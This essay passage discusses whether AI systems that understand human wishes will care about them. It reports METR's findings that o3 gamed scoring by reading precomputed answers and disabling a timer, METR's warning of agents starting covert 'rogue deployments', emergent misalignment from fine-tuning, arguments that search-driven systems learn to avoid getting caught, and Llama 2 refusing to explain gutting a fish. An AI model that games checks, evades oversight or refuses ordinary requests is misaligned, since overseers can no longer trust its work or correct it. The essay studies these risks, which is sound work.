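A few studies do find that people can understand others without caring about them. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a review, describes work by Lockwood and colleagues with 110 volunteers. Those with more psychopathic traits responded less to other people's emotions but were no worse at taking their perspective, while those with more autistic traits showed the reverse. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 121 prisoners and report in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* that imagining someone else in pain doesn't evoke empathy in people with psychopathy, though it usually does in healthy people. Dolan (2025), in *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind-reading ability*, reports a study in which more callous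 adults were better at working out what others were thinking.

The human evidence is weaker than the slogan that psychopaths understand people but don't care about them. It does suggest that understanding and caring can vary somewhat independently, since a person's skill at reading others is a poor guide to how much that person cares about them. We can't infer much about machines from it, because they may predict people without imagining anything. If understanding and caring usually go together in humans because both rely on the same emotional processes, a system with different processes would lack that link unless training created it.

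### Models that cheat and can say so

Older AI systems that gamed their objectives usually didn't know what people wanted from them. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners scored points in a way its designers hadn't intended, but it didn't know what a boat or a race was. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a different case, in which OpenAI's o3 was tested on programming and AI research tasks and sometimes raised its score by interfering with the scoring.

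In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, and returned that. The code also disabled the timer that measured its speed. The researchers then asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its cheating was what the user intended, so misunderstanding may have been part of the problem.

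How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of its runs across a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks where the model could see the whole scoring program, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run.

An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the model was considering the user's intention while it was cheating. Perhaps o3 had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it, like the models in the SimpleToM study that needed a reminder. METR's next test makes this less likely. The researchers added instructions to the task, such as "don't cheat" or "solve the problem in the intended way", and ran each version twenty times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 planned to cheat in a majority of runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists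 with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

METR raises the possibility that o3 treated the tasks as a game in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge, and concedes that the model could probably recognise that the prompt about real research was contrived. People who attempted the same tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. A few cheated in simpler ways, such as starting their clock late.

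These results fit the money-only system in the two-plan example. The model could report what people wanted, but that report had little influence on what it did. METR's explanation is that companies use reinforcement learning to train models to score highly on tasks like its tests, so behaviour that earned reward in training carried over to the tests, where the model received no reward.

The worry now extends to AI agents in real use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that would run without their developers' knowledge.

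### Why goal-seeking might favour indifference

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes gives a general reason to expect results like o3's. A system that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so it must have some way of finding actions that work. Byrnes sees only two ways it could do this in practice, by imitating skilled humans or by searching for whatever actions bring about the future it aims at.

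Searchers are ruthless by default because they use any available means that nobody has ruled out, unlike imitators, which copy people who mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes argues that this kind of search makes even harmless-sounding aims ruthless. For example, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying", because only detected lies reduce the score. He thinks most of today's language models seem decent enough because they get nearly all their abilities from imitation, but that imitation can't take a system far beyond what humans already know. Whoever builds a superintelligence will therefore have to rely on search, which will make it ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent that.

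Byrnes acknowledges humans as a counterexample to his argument, since they pursue long-term goals and invent new things, yet most are not ruthless. He attributes this to the social instincts that evolution gave us, and says nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent. A commenter on his post asks whether language models might already have acquired one by imitating human writing. If a model has absorbed human social attitudes this way, later training could produce a system that pursues long-term goals and keeps those attitudes, as people do. Byrnes replies that over a long enough period of independent learning, the influence of the original training would fade, and whatever method the system used to select new ideas would take over. Neither has an experiment that would settle the question. The commenter was deliberately arguing the optimists' side, and personally expects developers to make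 such systems ruthless by accident.

### How understanding could help training instil care

A system that already understands what people want may be easier to train to care about it. Training only has to connect that understanding to the system's behaviour, whereas otherwise it has to build the understanding at the same time. This is why it matters that language models learned about human values before they became very powerful, as Barnett pointed out in his argument with Yudkowsky and Bensinger.

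The most striking evidence that training can make use of existing concepts came from an experiment that made a model behave worse. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. The examples had nothing to do with politics or ethics. Afterwards the model gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, including some that praised leading Nazis or talked about AI enslaving humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code had no such effect.

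A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the model can already write as two characters, a careful assistant and a malicious one, and starts out 99 times as likely to write as the careful one. The malicious assistant would give insecure code 90 per cent of the time and the careful one would do so by mistake 5 per cent of the time. If training shifts the model towards whichever character better explains the examples, then after $n$ examples the odds in favour of the malicious one are

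$$\frac{1}{99}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.05}\right)^{n}.$$

After two examples the model would write as the malicious assistant 77 per cent of the time, and after three, 98 per cent. It would then take on the rest of that character, including the character's opinions. In the version with the security class, either assistant would supply the insecure code, so the examples favour neither and nothing changes. (Gradient descent doesn't follow this rule exactly, and the real training used thousands of examples.)

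Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that they could restore good behaviour in such a model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. They also found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to different characters, and one of these patterns controlled much of the bad behaviour. If traits are linked in this way, a company might not have to teach its care-home system about lounges, windows and visiting nurses one at a time, because enough examples of considerate behaviour might make it considerate in other situations too.

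But the same calculation shows a weakness in this hope. An assistant might be considerate because she cares, or because she expects somebody to check. If both kinds of assistant would behave identically in every training example, each example multiplies the odds between them by one, so training leaves the odds unchanged. Training can favour the one who cares only through examples where the two would act differently, and in those the assistant must believe that nobody will check. Developers could use a second model to spot bad behaviour and penalise it, but METR warns that this may teach a system to cheat in ways the second model can't detect. METR prefers to use the second model to find loopholes in the scoring and close them.

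### Whether a learned direction towards goodness is the right one

Yudkowsky and Soares call the result on emergent misalignment a minor piece of good news. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from the online supplement to their book, they accept that it may make weak AI systems easier to manage, but give two reasons why it doesn't help much with a superintelligence.

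One argument in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that whatever a model has learned to treat as goodness probably only resembles the real thing. It might, for example, give too much weight to what most people approve of and too little to uncomfortable truths. Its evidence includes Meta's Llama 2, which refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. Such mistakes do little harm in a chatbot, but a superintelligence that pursued the same notion of goodness as hard as it could would bring about outcomes its makers never wanted. The supplement also imagines a system that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so gives humanity the same best possible day over and over again. This scenario is not a forecast, but it shows how much harm one missing value could do.

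Their other reason is that a system can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. A language model can play many characters, and a little extra training makes it profess virtue or vice. ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but it has gone on to encourage them. They argue that the important part is the machinery that selects the character, and nobody knows how to make that machinery pursue one particular concept.

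Some critics think this sets the target too high. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* One possible answer to the question in his title is that a system may not need a complete and correct idea of goodness if it reliably refrains from a few things, such as overriding people who object or resisting correction. In the two-plan example, any loss above about 22 is enough to protect the lounge, even in a system that otherwise cares only about money. People could then find and correct the system's other mistakes.

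Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. They say in the supplement that nobody has to list every human value, because a system could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to achieve. They add that a system's willingness to let people correct it matters much more than getting its values exactly right. But they expect that willingness to be hard to preserve as the system grows more capable, since it interferes with the system's other goals. The protection in the two-plan example was fragile, because a system good at persuasion could avoid both the objections and the loss.

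The fish example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and refusing to gut a fish is a crude error that a more capable model could recognise and avoid. If training ties a system's behaviour to its concept of what people want, the behaviour might improve as the concept does. If training ties the behaviour to an early, crude version of that concept, the system could later develop a much better one and use it only for prediction, as Bensinger feared. Nobody has shown which happens in a system that keeps learning after it has become more capable than its makers.

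The experiments on emergent misalignment are somewhat reassuring about what drives the system. Narrow training changed behaviour in situations that had little in common, which suggests it altered something more general than a habit of writing bad code. It is encouraging that the damage was easy to repair, but also worrying. If 6,000 examples of bad code can undo a company's work on a model's character, and a few hundred harmless ones can restore it, then neither character is very stable. A superintelligence running a care home for ten years would learn from far more than 6,000 new experiences, most of which nobody would have chosen for their effect on its character.

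The most direct test would be to vary $s$. Researchers could give a system the same choice many times, change only its evidence about whether people could stop it, and see whether it ever took the lounge. A system that cared would pass however weak the residents seemed. A money-only system would also pass if it recognised the test and believed that the testers could still switch it off.
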